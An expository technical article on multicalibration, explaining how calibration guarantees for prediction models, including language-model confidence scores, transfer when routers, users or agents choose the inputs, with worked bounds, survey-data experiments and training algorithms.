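# Can confidence estimates stay honest when someone chooses the inputs? Multicalibration under strategic selection

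## Calibration, multicalibration and who chooses the inputs

Many prediction systems attach a probability to their output, such as a weather service's 60% chance of rain or a language model's 80% confidence in an answer. The standard test of these probabilities is calibration. For example, it should rain on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. A model can pass this test on one stream of inputs and fail it on another, so whoever chooses the inputs has some influence over whether the model's probabilities can be trusted.

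Multicalibration is stricter than calibration because it requires a model to be calibrated on many overlapping subsets of the inputs at once. Computer scientists proposed it in 2017 as a standard of fairness between groups of people, and researchers have since used it for other purposes, such as adapting a model to a new population. It is also a candidate defence when someone chooses the inputs. For example, a model that is calibrated on legal questions alone should stay calibrated for a customer who asks only legal questions.

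### Calibration and its error

Write x for an input, such as a question to a language model, and p(x) for the probability the model states. Write y for the outcome: 1 if the model's answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. Inputs arrive from some distribution, and E stands for an average over it. Perfect calibration, in the form that Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give in their survey of the field, is the condition

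E[ y | p(x) = v ] = v, for every value v that the model states.

Calibration is useful in practice because people can act on a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu point out that someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule.

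Real models miss the condition by some margin, and the usual measure of the miss is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = E | E[ y | p(x) ] − p(x) |.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between each stated value and the observed frequency, weighted by how often each value occurs. If a model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and gets 80% of those right, and assigns 60% to the rest and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

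Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Two calibrated forecasters can also give the same day different chances of rain, such as 60% and 30%, because each groups that day with a different set of other days.

### A calibrated model that is wrong about everything it sees

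Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Half of its questions are arithmetic, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are legal, where it is right 65% of the time. Overall it is right on (95 + 65) / 2 = 80% of questions, so its ECE is zero. But it is underconfident by 15 points on arithmetic and overconfident by 15 points on law.

If a selector, meaning whoever or whatever decides which inputs reach the model, sends only the legal questions, the model's accuracy is 65% but its confidence is still 80%. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.15, although the model and its answers haven't changed. If legal questions make up a share q of the traffic, accuracy is 0.95 − 0.30q and the calibration gap is |0.30q − 0.15|. The gap is zero only at q = 1/2, the mix on which the model looked calibrated.

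The selection rate is the fraction of the original inputs that the selector lets through, which here is one half. The density ratio of an input is its frequency after selection divided by its frequency before, which is 2 for each legal question and 0 for each arithmetic question. Selection here causes a covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome given the input does not, so the model is exactly as good at law as it was before.

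### Groups, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The obvious remedy is to check the model on legal and arithmetic questions separately. Roth's draft textbook *Uncertain* represents a group as a function g, with g(x) = 1 for members and g(x) = 0 for everything else. Groups may overlap, so a legal question in Spanish belongs to "legal", "Spanish" and "all questions". The group class is the collection of groups on which somebody requires the model to be calibrated.

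Multiaccuracy is the weaker demand. On every group in the class, the average prediction must equal the average outcome. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, who gave the notion its name, write it with a tolerance α and with weightings c(x) between −1 and 1 in place of strict membership:

E[ c(x) · (p(x) − y) ] ≤ α, for every c in the class.

With c equal to 1 on legal questions and 0 on arithmetic, the 80% model scores 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so it fails for any tolerance below 0.075. Fractional weights matter because selectors often pass only a fraction of some kinds of question. A selector that passes every legal question and a third of the arithmetic corresponds to c = 1 on legal questions and c = 1/3 on arithmetic. Three quarters of the questions it passes are legal, and the model is right on 72.5% of all the questions it passes.

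A model can be multiaccurate and still give misleading confidence estimates. Suppose a revised model assigns 95% confidence to its arithmetic answers. On law, it assigns 90% to half its answers and 40% to the other half, but 65% of the answers in each half are correct. Its average confidence on law is 65%, which matches its accuracy, but the 90% estimates are 25 points too high.

Multicalibration closes this hole by requiring calibration at every stated value within every group:

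E[ y | p(x) = v, g(x) = 1 ] = v, for every group g in the class and every value v.

A model that assigns 95% confidence to its arithmetic answers and 65% to its law answers meets the condition for those two groups. A model that varies its confidence within law would also meet it, as long as each confidence level it uses there is calibrated.

A model fitted to finite data can't be expected to achieve exact equality, and the literature has several approximate versions. Roth's version squares the gap at each value, averages the squares within the group g, and requires the average to be at most α/μ(g), where μ(g) is the share of all inputs that fall in g. For the original 80% model on law, the squared gap is 0.15² = 0.0225 and μ is 1/2, so the model fails whenever α is below about 0.011. The bound is looser for small groups because a sample contains fewer of their members. At α = 0.01, a group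 that makes up 1% of the inputs may have an average squared gap of 1, the largest possible, so the bound doesn't constrain the model on that group.

If the class contained every conceivable subset, only a model that knew the true probability for every input could pass, and as Kim and colleagues note, no small sample of data can supply that knowledge. Every multicalibration guarantee is therefore relative to a chosen class. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a predictor of whether a language model's answers are correct, already multicalibrated across question topics. It looked well calibrated on computer-security answers to which it gave 70–80% confidence, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. They then split those answers by the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Accuracy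 was 50.0% where the reasoning weighed several plausible answers and 90.6% elsewhere, though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. This repeats the arithmetic and legal case within a single topic, and a selector who could see the reasoning could exploit it. Multicalibration across topics offered no protection because the class did not include subsets defined by the reasoning.

### A fairness idea

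Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, using the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. Members of a disadvantaged community repay less often on average, and because the bank can make more profit elsewhere, its algorithm gives all of them the same low probability of repayment. If that probability equals the community's true average, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but its qualified borrowers still lose out.

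Requiring calibration for a few large groups, defined by race or sex, does not help those borrowers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead required calibration on every sufficiently large subset that a given class of simple computations can identify, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees. If one of those computations identifies the qualified borrowers, the bank can no longer overlook them. The paper also gave an algorithm that finds miscalibrated subsets and corrects the predictions for them, one subset at a time.

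They excluded subsets that can be identified only after the outcomes are known. In their illustration, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor complains that the forecast was too pessimistic for the two sunny days, but nobody could have told those days from the other eight in advance. Similarly, a selector who sees outcomes before choosing can make any forecast short of certainty look miscalibrated, so the question is only interesting for selectors who choose before seeing outcomes.

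In the fairness setting, the population is fixed and the concern is the model, which may be built carelessly or even, as Kim and colleagues allow, built to discriminate. Under strategic selection, the concern is how the inputs are chosen. The same mathematics of groups applies, but the groups are now inputs that somebody might choose to send rather than people whom a lender might neglect.

### Routers, users and agents

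A router is a program that passes each query to one of several models. To explain why operators use routers, *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) describes pools in which small models handle simple instructions and factual queries, while larger or specialised ones handle mathematics, biomedical questions and long documents. Each model then receives queries that may be very different from the data on which its developer checked its calibration.

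Users also choose inputs, mostly without any strategy. A law firm asks legal questions, and somebody in Jakarta writes in Indonesian. Language matters for confidence estimates. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that a language model's last layer gives the best-calibrated confidence for English, but an earlier layer does better for nearly all other languages. Other users do choose strategically, for example by looking for questions that a model answers confidently and wrongly.

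The model itself also selects inputs when it works as an agent, running searches, opening files and splitting a job into steps in a loop. Each action helps determine the next input, so the model's tendencies shape the stream of inputs on which its own stated probabilities must be calibrated.

### How powerful is the selector?

How a selector can affect calibration depends more on the information it can use to choose inputs than on whether it is a router, a user or an agent.

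The weakest selectors apply a fixed rule to the input alone, such as sending only legal questions or dropping everything over a thousand words. If the inputs that the rule selects are one of the groups in the class, a multicalibrated predictor is by definition calibrated on them.

A stronger selector also uses the model's stated probability, as a router does when it forwards every answer scored below 90% to a slower system. The inputs it picks form a prediction-dependent group, one whose membership depends on the score as well as the input. The score is itself computed from the input, so this is still a rule about inputs, but the rule changes whenever someone corrects the model. This kind of selection can have a large effect on calibration. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score candidate answers. Taken singly, answers with scores of 80–90% were right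 92% of the time. When the system generated 32 candidates and used the same model to keep the one with the highest score, winners in that range were right only 78% of the time.

These two levels have a formal counterpart in work on auditing. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a program that estimates five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's own probabilities, and tries to tell which it has. If the board sees only files and outcomes, a program that passes the test is essentially multiaccurate. If it also sees the program's estimate for each patient, the matching requirement is multicalibration, a correspondence that *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also uses. An auditor and a hostile selector both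 look for a set of inputs on which the estimates are wrong, so it makes sense that what each can see determines how much the model must guarantee. Dwork and colleagues add two higher levels, at which the board may query the program on any patient or read its code, and predictors that pass these tests can need to be far larger.

Selectors that adapt to what the model has done so far are even more powerful. A user who notices that the model does badly on contract questions will ask more of them. An oblivious selector, by contrast, fixes all its choices in advance. Adaptation is a problem for the batch approach, in which a developer fits the model once to a fixed sample and then leaves it unchanged. Roth describes the online alternative as a game played in rounds. In each round, an adversary picks an input and its outcome, the model receives the input and makes a prediction, and then the outcome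 is revealed. The inputs and outcomes need not come from any underlying distribution. Calibration is instead measured over the rounds played, so the outcome should have occurred in about 70% of the rounds where the model predicted 70%.

At the top of the order are selectors with information or computing power that the calibrator lacks. A lawyer may know that a court overturned a precedent last week. Dwork and colleagues describe a purer case. Half of all inputs always have outcome 1, the other half always have outcome 0, and no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. A prediction of 1/2 everywhere is then the best that any efficient model can do, and no efficient auditor can fault it. A selector who somehow knew the division could send only the zeros, and every prediction would be off by 50 points. (Some researchers worry that a very capable AI could stand in this position towards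 its own errors.)

### Choosing inputs and inventing them

All of these selectors might choose only natural inputs, meaning ones that the original distribution could have produced. Their choices then change only how common each input is, so data from the original distribution remain relevant, however lopsided the selection. But a selector can also invent inputs. A user can ask about a statute that does not exist, or append a string of characters that no ordinary person would type. Such inputs had zero or almost zero probability when the developer measured calibration. They contributed little or nothing to the averages above, so a perfectly multicalibrated model can report any confidence on them. If an input's original probability was zero, no finite density ratio describes the change.

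Under selection, confidence is honest when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies on the inputs the selector actually supplies. This definition does not concern the model's intentions. Whether confidence is honest also depends on the selector. The model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer is honest for someone who sends law and arithmetic questions in equal parts, but overconfident for the law firm. Honest confidence can also be uninformative. If a model assigned 65% to its answer on every legal question, its confidence would be honest for the firm, but the firm would still have to work out which third or so of the answers were wrong.

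## Why calibration on groups carries over to selected inputs

Selecting among natural inputs changes only how often each one comes up, so the model's average error on the selected inputs is a weighted average of its errors on the original inputs. A multiaccurate model keeps a class of such weighted averages small. A few lines of algebra make this precise and show when it fails.

### The reweighting identity

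Write w(x) for the density ratio of input x, E_sel for an average over the selected inputs and E, as before, for an average over the original ones. To average a quantity over the selected inputs, one can average it over the original inputs and count each input w(x) times. For the gap between stated probability and outcome, this gives

E_sel[ p(x) − y ] = E[ w(x) · (p(x) − y) ].

The identity holds only under covariate shift, so it fails if selection changes the probability of an outcome given the input. It also requires w(x) to be finite, so every input the selector supplies must have had some chance of occurring under the original distribution.

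We can check this with the model that assigns 80% to every answer. For the law firm, w is 2 on legal questions and 0 on arithmetic, so the right-hand side is 0.5 × 2 × 0.15 + 0 = 0.15, which matches the firm's 15-point overconfidence.

The right-hand side is also the quantity that multiaccuracy controls, with w in place of the weighting c. If w belongs to the group class, the average error on the selected inputs is at most α. (For this to cover underconfidence too, the class must contain −c whenever it contains c.)

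In practice the class will rarely contain w exactly. Suppose it contains some c that is close to w, in the sense that the average of |w(x) − c(x)| over the original inputs is at most δ. The error then splits into two parts:

E[ w(x) · (p(x) − y) ] = E[ c(x) · (p(x) − y) ] + E[ (w(x) − c(x)) · (p(x) − y) ].

Multiaccuracy keeps the part with c alone within α. In the remaining part, p(x) − y always lies between −1 and 1, so the whole term is at most δ. Together,

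| E_sel[ p(x) − y ] | ≤ α + δ.

### Yes-or-no rules and the selection rate

A rule is usually easier to describe than a density ratio. Let c(x) be 1 if the selector passes x and 0 if it drops it, and let γ be the selection rate, the average of c(x) over the original inputs. Every input that passes becomes 1/γ times as common, so w(x) = c(x)/γ. If c is in the class, then

| E_sel[ p(x) − y ] | = | E[ c(x) · (p(x) − y) ] | / γ ≤ α/γ.

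With α = 0.01, a rule that selects half of all inputs can produce an average error of at most 2 percentage points. The bound rises to 5 points at a selection rate of 20% and to 20 points at 5%. At 1% it reaches 100 points and is vacuous, since the error can never be larger than that.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) derives the same bound for any nonnegative weighting in the class, with γ as the weighting's average. This covers selectors that pass only a fraction of some kinds of input. The selector that passes every legal question and a third of the arithmetic questions has γ = 2/3, so the bound is 1.5α. Under this rule, the density ratio of a legal question is also 1.5. Whenever the weighting's largest value is 1, the bound is α times the selection's largest density ratio.

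The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the model, because the original 80% model reaches it. That model has a multiaccuracy error of 0.075 on legal questions, and dividing by γ = 1/2 gives 0.15, exactly the error the firm sees.

The bound α + δ contains no γ because the class is assumed to include weightings as large as w. For a rule that passes 1% of inputs, w is 100 on those inputs, so keeping the weighted error below α means keeping the error of the plain yes-or-no rule below α/100.

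A mismatch between the rule and the class also matters more when the selected questions are rare. Suppose the class contains the questions that a keyword filter marks as legal, and the filter disagrees with the firm's choices on 2% of all questions. The same splitting argument gives a bound of (0.01 + 0.02)/γ, which is 6 points if the firm's questions make up half the traffic and 60 points if they make up 5% of it.

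### One model for every rule in the class

The developer fits the model once, and the bound then holds for every rule in the class, so the developer doesn't have to guess which rule a selector will use. Even if the selector studies the model first and picks the rule in the class that makes the average error largest, that error will still be at most α/γ.

Switching rules doesn't help a selector either. Suppose that in each round it uses everything it has seen so far to choose a rule from the class, and the next input is a fresh draw from the original distribution that satisfies the rule. The expected error on that input is at most α divided by the rule's selection rate, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If α is 0.01 and the selector alternates between a rule that selects 50% of inputs and one that selects 20%, the expected average error is at most 3.5 percentage points. Chance variation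 in the average over n rounds is typically at most about 1/√n, or one percentage point after 10,000 rounds.

This argument requires the selector to fix its rule before seeing the draw. A selector that searches a thousand candidate questions and sends its favorite has an effective selection rate of one in a thousand. A selector that resends questions after seeing their outcomes is selecting by outcome, which violates the covariate shift condition.

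### Universal adaptability

A version of this problem arises in surveys and medicine, where people often apply a model to a different population from the one it was fitted on. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) gives the example of the Framingham risk score for heart disease, which overestimates risk in Asian populations.

The standard remedy is propensity score reweighting. An analyst has a source sample with known outcomes and a target sample without them, and wants the average outcome in the target population. She estimates the propensity score e(x), the probability that a person with features x comes from the source rather than the target. If source and target have equal weight, the odds (1 − e(x))/e(x) are the density ratio w(x), and averaging the source outcomes weighted by w(x) gives the target average. But each new target requires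 a new sample and a new fit.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, wanted a single predictor, built from source data alone, that would do about as well on every target. To use it, an analyst simply averages p(x) over the people in the target sample. They fix a class Σ of candidate propensity scores, for example everything that a logistic regression can express, and call a predictor (Σ, β)-universally adaptable if, for every target population,

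error of averaging p(x) ≤ error of reweighting with the best-fitting score in Σ + β.

A predictor that gave the true probability for every input would meet this definition with β = 0 for any class, as Kim and Kern note in their slides, *Universal Adaptability*. Learning such a predictor is infeasible, so they aim instead for one that is valid under a restricted class of shifts.

The theorem takes as its group class the odds (1 − σ(x))/σ(x) for every σ in Σ. If p is multiaccurate on this class with tolerance α, it is universally adaptable with β = α + Δ(σ) for any σ in Σ, where Δ(σ) is the average absolute difference between the odds under σ and the true odds. The derivation above, which called this difference δ, already bounds the predictor's error by α + δ. Adding the rival method's error can only loosen that bound, so the theorem follows. If Σ contains the true propensity score, Δ is zero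 for that score and the predictor's error is at most α, even though building it used no data from the target.

This moves the work from a model's many users to its one developer. Distributionally robust optimisation, another approach to unknown shifts, trains a model for the worst case within a range of distributions. Kern and colleagues point out that with this approach the best predictor may be risk-sensitive, whereas with multiaccuracy the target is still the true average.

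### A test on mortality data

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American household surveys linked to death records. The source was a health and nutrition survey (NHANES) of 20,050 adults, and the target was a health interview survey (NHIS) of 19,738. They estimated the share of people who died within 15 years, using age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, smoking, body mass index and a few other features. The populations differed considerably. People aged 75 and over made up 13.7% of the source but 6.8% of the target, and overall mortality was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target.

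They then repeated the estimate for each of 12 demographic groups. Restricting the target to one group adds a yes-or-no selection, of the kind discussed above, to the shift between the surveys. They compared the plain source average, reweighting with one overall propensity score, reweighting with a separate score for each group, an ordinary random forest, and the same forest corrected for multiaccuracy using only source data. The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points for the whole target and six of the groups.

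| Target | True mortality | Source average | Overall reweighting | Group-specific reweighting | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57% | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 16.48% | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23% | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 65–69 | 45.52% | 3.09 | 4.23 | 5.23 | 3.52 | 1.99 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25% | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
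| Hispanic | 10.18% | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Other ethnicity | 8.96% | 6.66 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 3.52 | 2.06 |

The correction reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups. The exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom it rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points. Group-specific reweighting had access to the target, but the corrected forest was closer to the truth in seven groups and further away in five. This supports only the claim that the two methods are competitive. For ages 18–24, the error was small in absolute terms, at 1.76 points, but that is 79% of the true rate.

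The method has since spread to other kinds of data. *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (Ye and Li, 2024) adapts it to survival studies in which some patients' outcomes are only partly observed. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies multicalibration to language models that estimate how common a category is in a population. Kern and colleagues used multiaccuracy to correct estimates of how much a treatment helps different people, and found lower bias and squared error in simulations with increasingly large shifts. They also found that methods designed specifically for treatment effects use the data more efficiently when the population doesn't change.

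### What full multicalibration adds

Kim and colleagues use the word "multicalibration", but a footnote explains that they mean a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy. This is enough for estimating a population average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Someone who acts on individual confidence estimates needs more. The model that marked its legal answers 90% or 40% had no average error on law, even though its estimates were wrong at those two confidence levels.

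The reweighting argument carries over to this case if one applies it separately to each stated value v. Suppose the model is multicalibrated in the sense that, for every c in the class, the absolute values of

E[ c(x) · (p(x) − y) · 1{p(x) = v} ]

add up to at most α over all values v, where 1{p(x) = v} is 1 when the model states v and 0 otherwise. Dividing by γ turns each term into the corresponding average over the selected inputs. Their sum is then the expected calibration error after selection, so

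ECE on the selected inputs ≤ α/γ.

Roth states a result of this form for yes-or-no groups. The bound depends on how α is defined. The squared version of multicalibration, which *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies to language models, guarantees only an ECE of at most √(α/γ). At α = 0.01 and a selection rate of 20%, that bound is 22 percentage points rather than 5.

A selected population may itself contain groups that matter. A law firm sends only legal questions, and one of its offices sends only those in Spanish. Ye and Li prove a transfer theorem for such cases. Take a class of possible shifts and a class of groups that should remain calibrated after the shift, and require multicalibration on the original distribution for every product of a shift and a group, with tolerance α. After selection, the model is then multicalibrated on the groups with tolerance

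α + K² · d,

where d is the root-mean-square distance between the true density ratio and the nearest shift in the class, and K is a constant that limits the size of the weights and predictions involved.

In the example, the class has to contain "legal and Spanish" as well as "legal" and "Spanish". If legal questions are half of all inputs and a tenth of those are in Spanish, the office's selection rate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows an average error of up to 0.01 / 0.05 = 20 percentage points. Each further stage of selection multiplies the overall rate by its own, so a chain of selectors can make the guarantee too weak to be useful even if no single stage is very selective.

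Some results also bound how far the predictions are from the truth. *HappyMap* (2023) extends universal adaptability to the squared distance between the prediction and the true probability. Besides a class of density ratios, this requires a class of candidate predictors, at least one of which must be close to the truth. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that with a rich enough group class, a multicalibrated model has a squared error within 3ε of the best possible on every shifted distribution they consider. But the theorem requires a tolerance of ε⁶/(256m²), where m is the number of different probabilities the model outputs. For ε = 0.01 and m = 10, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. No realistic sample could verify this, so the theorem is better read as showing that accuracy can transfer in principle.

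### Rules outside the class

The guarantees fail first for selection rules that the class doesn't represent. Suppose a model assigns 65% to every legal answer and is perfectly calibrated on "legal" and "arithmetic", the only groups in its class. If it is right on 50% of contract questions and 80% of criminal ones, and the two are equally common, then a selector that sends only contract questions makes it overconfident by 15 points. Although α is zero and the selection rate is not small, at 25%, the bound α + δ is vacuous because the distance δ is 1. The density ratio is 4 on contract questions and 0 elsewhere, and even the best rescaled match from the class differs from it by 1 on average.

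Kim and colleagues tested how much the match matters in a second experiment, using data from the Pew Research Center. The source sample was 31,319 interviews with online survey volunteers, and the reference sample was 20,000 observations from high-quality surveys. The outcome was whether a person had voted in the 2014 midterm election. To create extreme shifts, they estimated the propensity odds between the two samples and raised them to a power q, so a larger q exaggerated the difference. They did this with three kinds of propensity model: a logistic regression, a logistic regression with feature interactions, and a decision tree.

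The bias of the plain source average and of an uncorrected random forest grew linearly with q. Reweighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied widely, especially under the logistic shifts. A forest corrected with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, kept its overall error low and varied less. A forest corrected with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift but made considerable errors under the logistic shifts. The two corrected forests differed only in the functions used to look for errors, so a developer's choice of these functions can determine whether the guarantee is useful against a particular selector.

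In Ye and Li's simulations, by contrast, trees worked best when the subgroups were curved and interacting and nobody had specified them in advance. Trees reduced both bias and squared error much more than corrections based on constants or linear functions, which helped little. Ye and Li recommend building likely shifts into the class when the developer knows them, and using a flexible class such as trees otherwise. But when they withheld the features that defined the groups, even trees barely improved calibration.

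### Rare selections

Even when a selection rule belongs to the class, the bound means little if the rule selects too few inputs. A better proof wouldn't fix this, because the error on those inputs can be large. Suppose a model is always wrong on 1% of inputs, such as questions about one obscure tax, yet assigns 100% confidence to every answer there. These inputs contribute 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the multiaccuracy error, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If a selector picks only these inputs, every answer it gets is wrong and has 100% confidence.

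To guarantee an error of at most 5 points at a selection rate of 1%, the developer would need α = 0.0005. At a rate of one in a million, the developer would need α = 0.00000005. Any single question has a tiny share of the original distribution, so a user who keeps sending the same question is making an extremely rare selection, even if the question is ordinary. The guarantee is therefore useful for selectors with broad preferences, such as a firm that asks about one field of law, but nearly useless for a selector that has found a single question on which the model's confidence is wrong.

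The error on a rare group can be well below what the bound permits. In the mortality study, people of "other" ethnicity were 1.55% of the source. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bound would permit an error of about 65 percentage points for a rule that selects a group this small, but the corrected forest was off by 2. Age and health probably predict mortality similarly across ethnic groups, so data about everyone else helped. The error is less likely to be this small when a selector looks for inputs where the model is wrong.

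### Invented inputs

Suppose a user makes up a court case and asks the model what the court decided. The model describes a ruling with 90% confidence and is wrong. Multicalibration doesn't limit errors on inputs that had zero probability in the original distribution, so even a model with α = 0 may respond this way. If the user sends the prompt a thousand times, the average error will still be 90 points, because the error is the same every time.

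The published theorems assume that selection never produces inputs that were impossible before. Kern and colleagues require a finite density ratio, and Wu and colleagues require absolutely continuous distributions. Kim and Kern say in a slide headed "Not a Panacea" that neither multicalibration nor propensity scoring can create information about a population that is missing from the source.

Enlarging the group class doesn't help, because a group of made-up cases has no data with which to correct the model. A developer who expects such prompts can add examples to the calibration data, so that they are rare there rather than absent. If made-up cases are 2% of the new mix and form a group in the class, a tolerance of 0.001 limits the average error on them to 5 percentage points. This protects against users whose made-up cases closely resemble the developer's examples, but not against a user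 who keeps sending a single made-up case or invents a kind the developer didn't anticipate.

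## How multicalibrated predictors are trained and how much data they need

The bounds so far take the tolerance α as given. To achieve a small α, a developer has to find the groups on which the model's confidence is wrong and correct it there, using a limited number of answers marked right or wrong.

### One correction at a time

The basic algorithm leaves the model's answers alone and changes only the probabilities attached to them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave the original version. A simpler one, which *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* sets out, works as follows:

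1. Round every stated probability to a grid with spacing α.
2. For every group g and grid value v, take the inputs in g to which the model assigns v. Call these inputs a cell. Compute the cell's share of all inputs, μ, and its bias Δ, which is the average outcome minus v.
3. If every group is within the tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest μΔ², add Δ to the stated probability there, round again and go back to step 2.

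For the model that assigns 80% to every answer, the cell "legal, 80%" has μ = 1/2 and Δ = −0.15, so the algorithm lowers those answers to 65%. It then raises the arithmetic answers to 95% and is finished. Overlapping groups usually need more passes. For example, lowering the confidence of all legal answers also lowers it for legal answers in Spanish, where the confidence may have been right before.

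The process always ends, because each correction reduces the model's squared error. This is the average of (p(x) − y)² over all inputs, also known as the Brier score. Within a cell, y − v averages Δ, so moving the stated value from v to v + Δ changes the cell's squared error by

E[ (y − v)² ] − E[ (y − v − Δ)² ] = 2Δ · E[ y − v ] − Δ² = Δ².

The error over all inputs therefore falls by μΔ². In the example, each of the two corrections lowers it by 0.5 × 0.0225 = 0.01125, so together they reduce it from 0.16 to 0.1375.

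If a group violates the tolerance, the values of μΔ² for its cells add up to more than α. There are only about 1/α grid values, so at least one of these cells has a μΔ² of about α² or more, and correcting it lowers the squared error by about that much. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most about 1/α² corrections. Rounding undoes part of each reduction, and the proven limit is 4/α², or 40,000 corrections at α = 0.01. This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups. The finished predictor is the original model plus a list of corrections, so it stays compact even if the class of groups is huge.

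Adding groups can still make the result worse. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common inputs whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6, and to which the model assigns 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The tolerance is 0.2. If the only group contains the first two inputs, the algorithm corrects them to 1 and 0 and leaves the third alone. If a second group contains all three inputs, the algorithm moves the first and third together to 0.8, the value the second already has, because that gives the largest gain. Every group is then within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. The average squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.05 with one group and 0.24 with two. A smaller tolerance wouldn't separate the first two inputs again, because both groups contain both of them.

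### Searching a large class of groups

Step 2 checks every group, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. That is manageable for a few hundred topics. But if each question has 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by four of those attributes, such as "legal, in Spanish, over 200 words and not about contracts".

A faster search would have to learn where the errors are instead of checking each group in turn. One approach is to label every input x with its error y − p(x) and look for a rule that predicts the labels. Agnostic learning is the task of finding the best such rule in a class without assuming that any rule in the class fits well. Weak agnostic learning only requires that, whenever some rule in the class has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, the learner returns a rule, possibly from outside the class, with a correlation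 of at least some smaller τ. This is enough for multicalibration because any rule that correlates with the errors shows how to shift the predictions to reduce the squared error.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that any method for training a multicalibrated model yields a weak agnostic learner. This is because if some group in the class correlates with the outcomes, the model's predictions must correlate with the outcomes too. Computer scientists regard agnostic learning as very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some classes must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

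In practice, developers use learning methods that search well on typical data but have no such worst-case guarantee. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Meta uses. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the current stated probability as an extra feature, so a single branch can isolate a group such as "legal, in Spanish, stated probability 70–80%". Developers specify the features that may define groups but don't have to list the groups themselves.

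Each fit changes the stated probabilities and can create new biases, so the method repeats the fit over several rounds. It used 20 to 35 rounds on four large census datasets. Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on 6 of 11 datasets. With 1,000 groups, a prediction took about 20 microseconds, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the error on the training data falls at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, a rate at which halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

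### Reusing the same data

The squared-error argument assumes that the developer knows each cell's true bias, but a sample gives only an estimate. In a cell of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves the observed accuracy by about 9 points. The algorithm makes this worse by choosing the cell with the largest apparent bias, which may be the one with the largest sampling error.

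If the developer could list all the checks in advance, the usual remedy would need little extra data, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks. This works for multiaccuracy, where the groups are fixed. In multicalibration, however, the cells depend on the stated probabilities, and those depend on earlier corrections made using the data. Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would be safe but would use more data than necessary.

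Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead put a noisy filter between the algorithm and a single sample. The algorithm submits its current estimate for a cell. If the estimate is close to the sample average, the filter replies only that it is close enough. Otherwise it returns a new average with noise added. The noise ensures differential privacy, which means that replacing any one example barely changes the distribution of replies. A procedure that depends so little on any one example can't closely fit the quirks of the sample, so its results carry over to new data. Most replies are "close enough", and these reveal very little about the sample, so the algorithm can keep reusing it. The squared-error argument limits how many new averages the filter returns.

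For an error of at most α within every group that makes up at least a share γ of inputs, this method needs about

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

samples. The simplest version with fresh samples needs α⁶γ⁶ in the denominator. Multiaccuracy alone needs only α²γ there.

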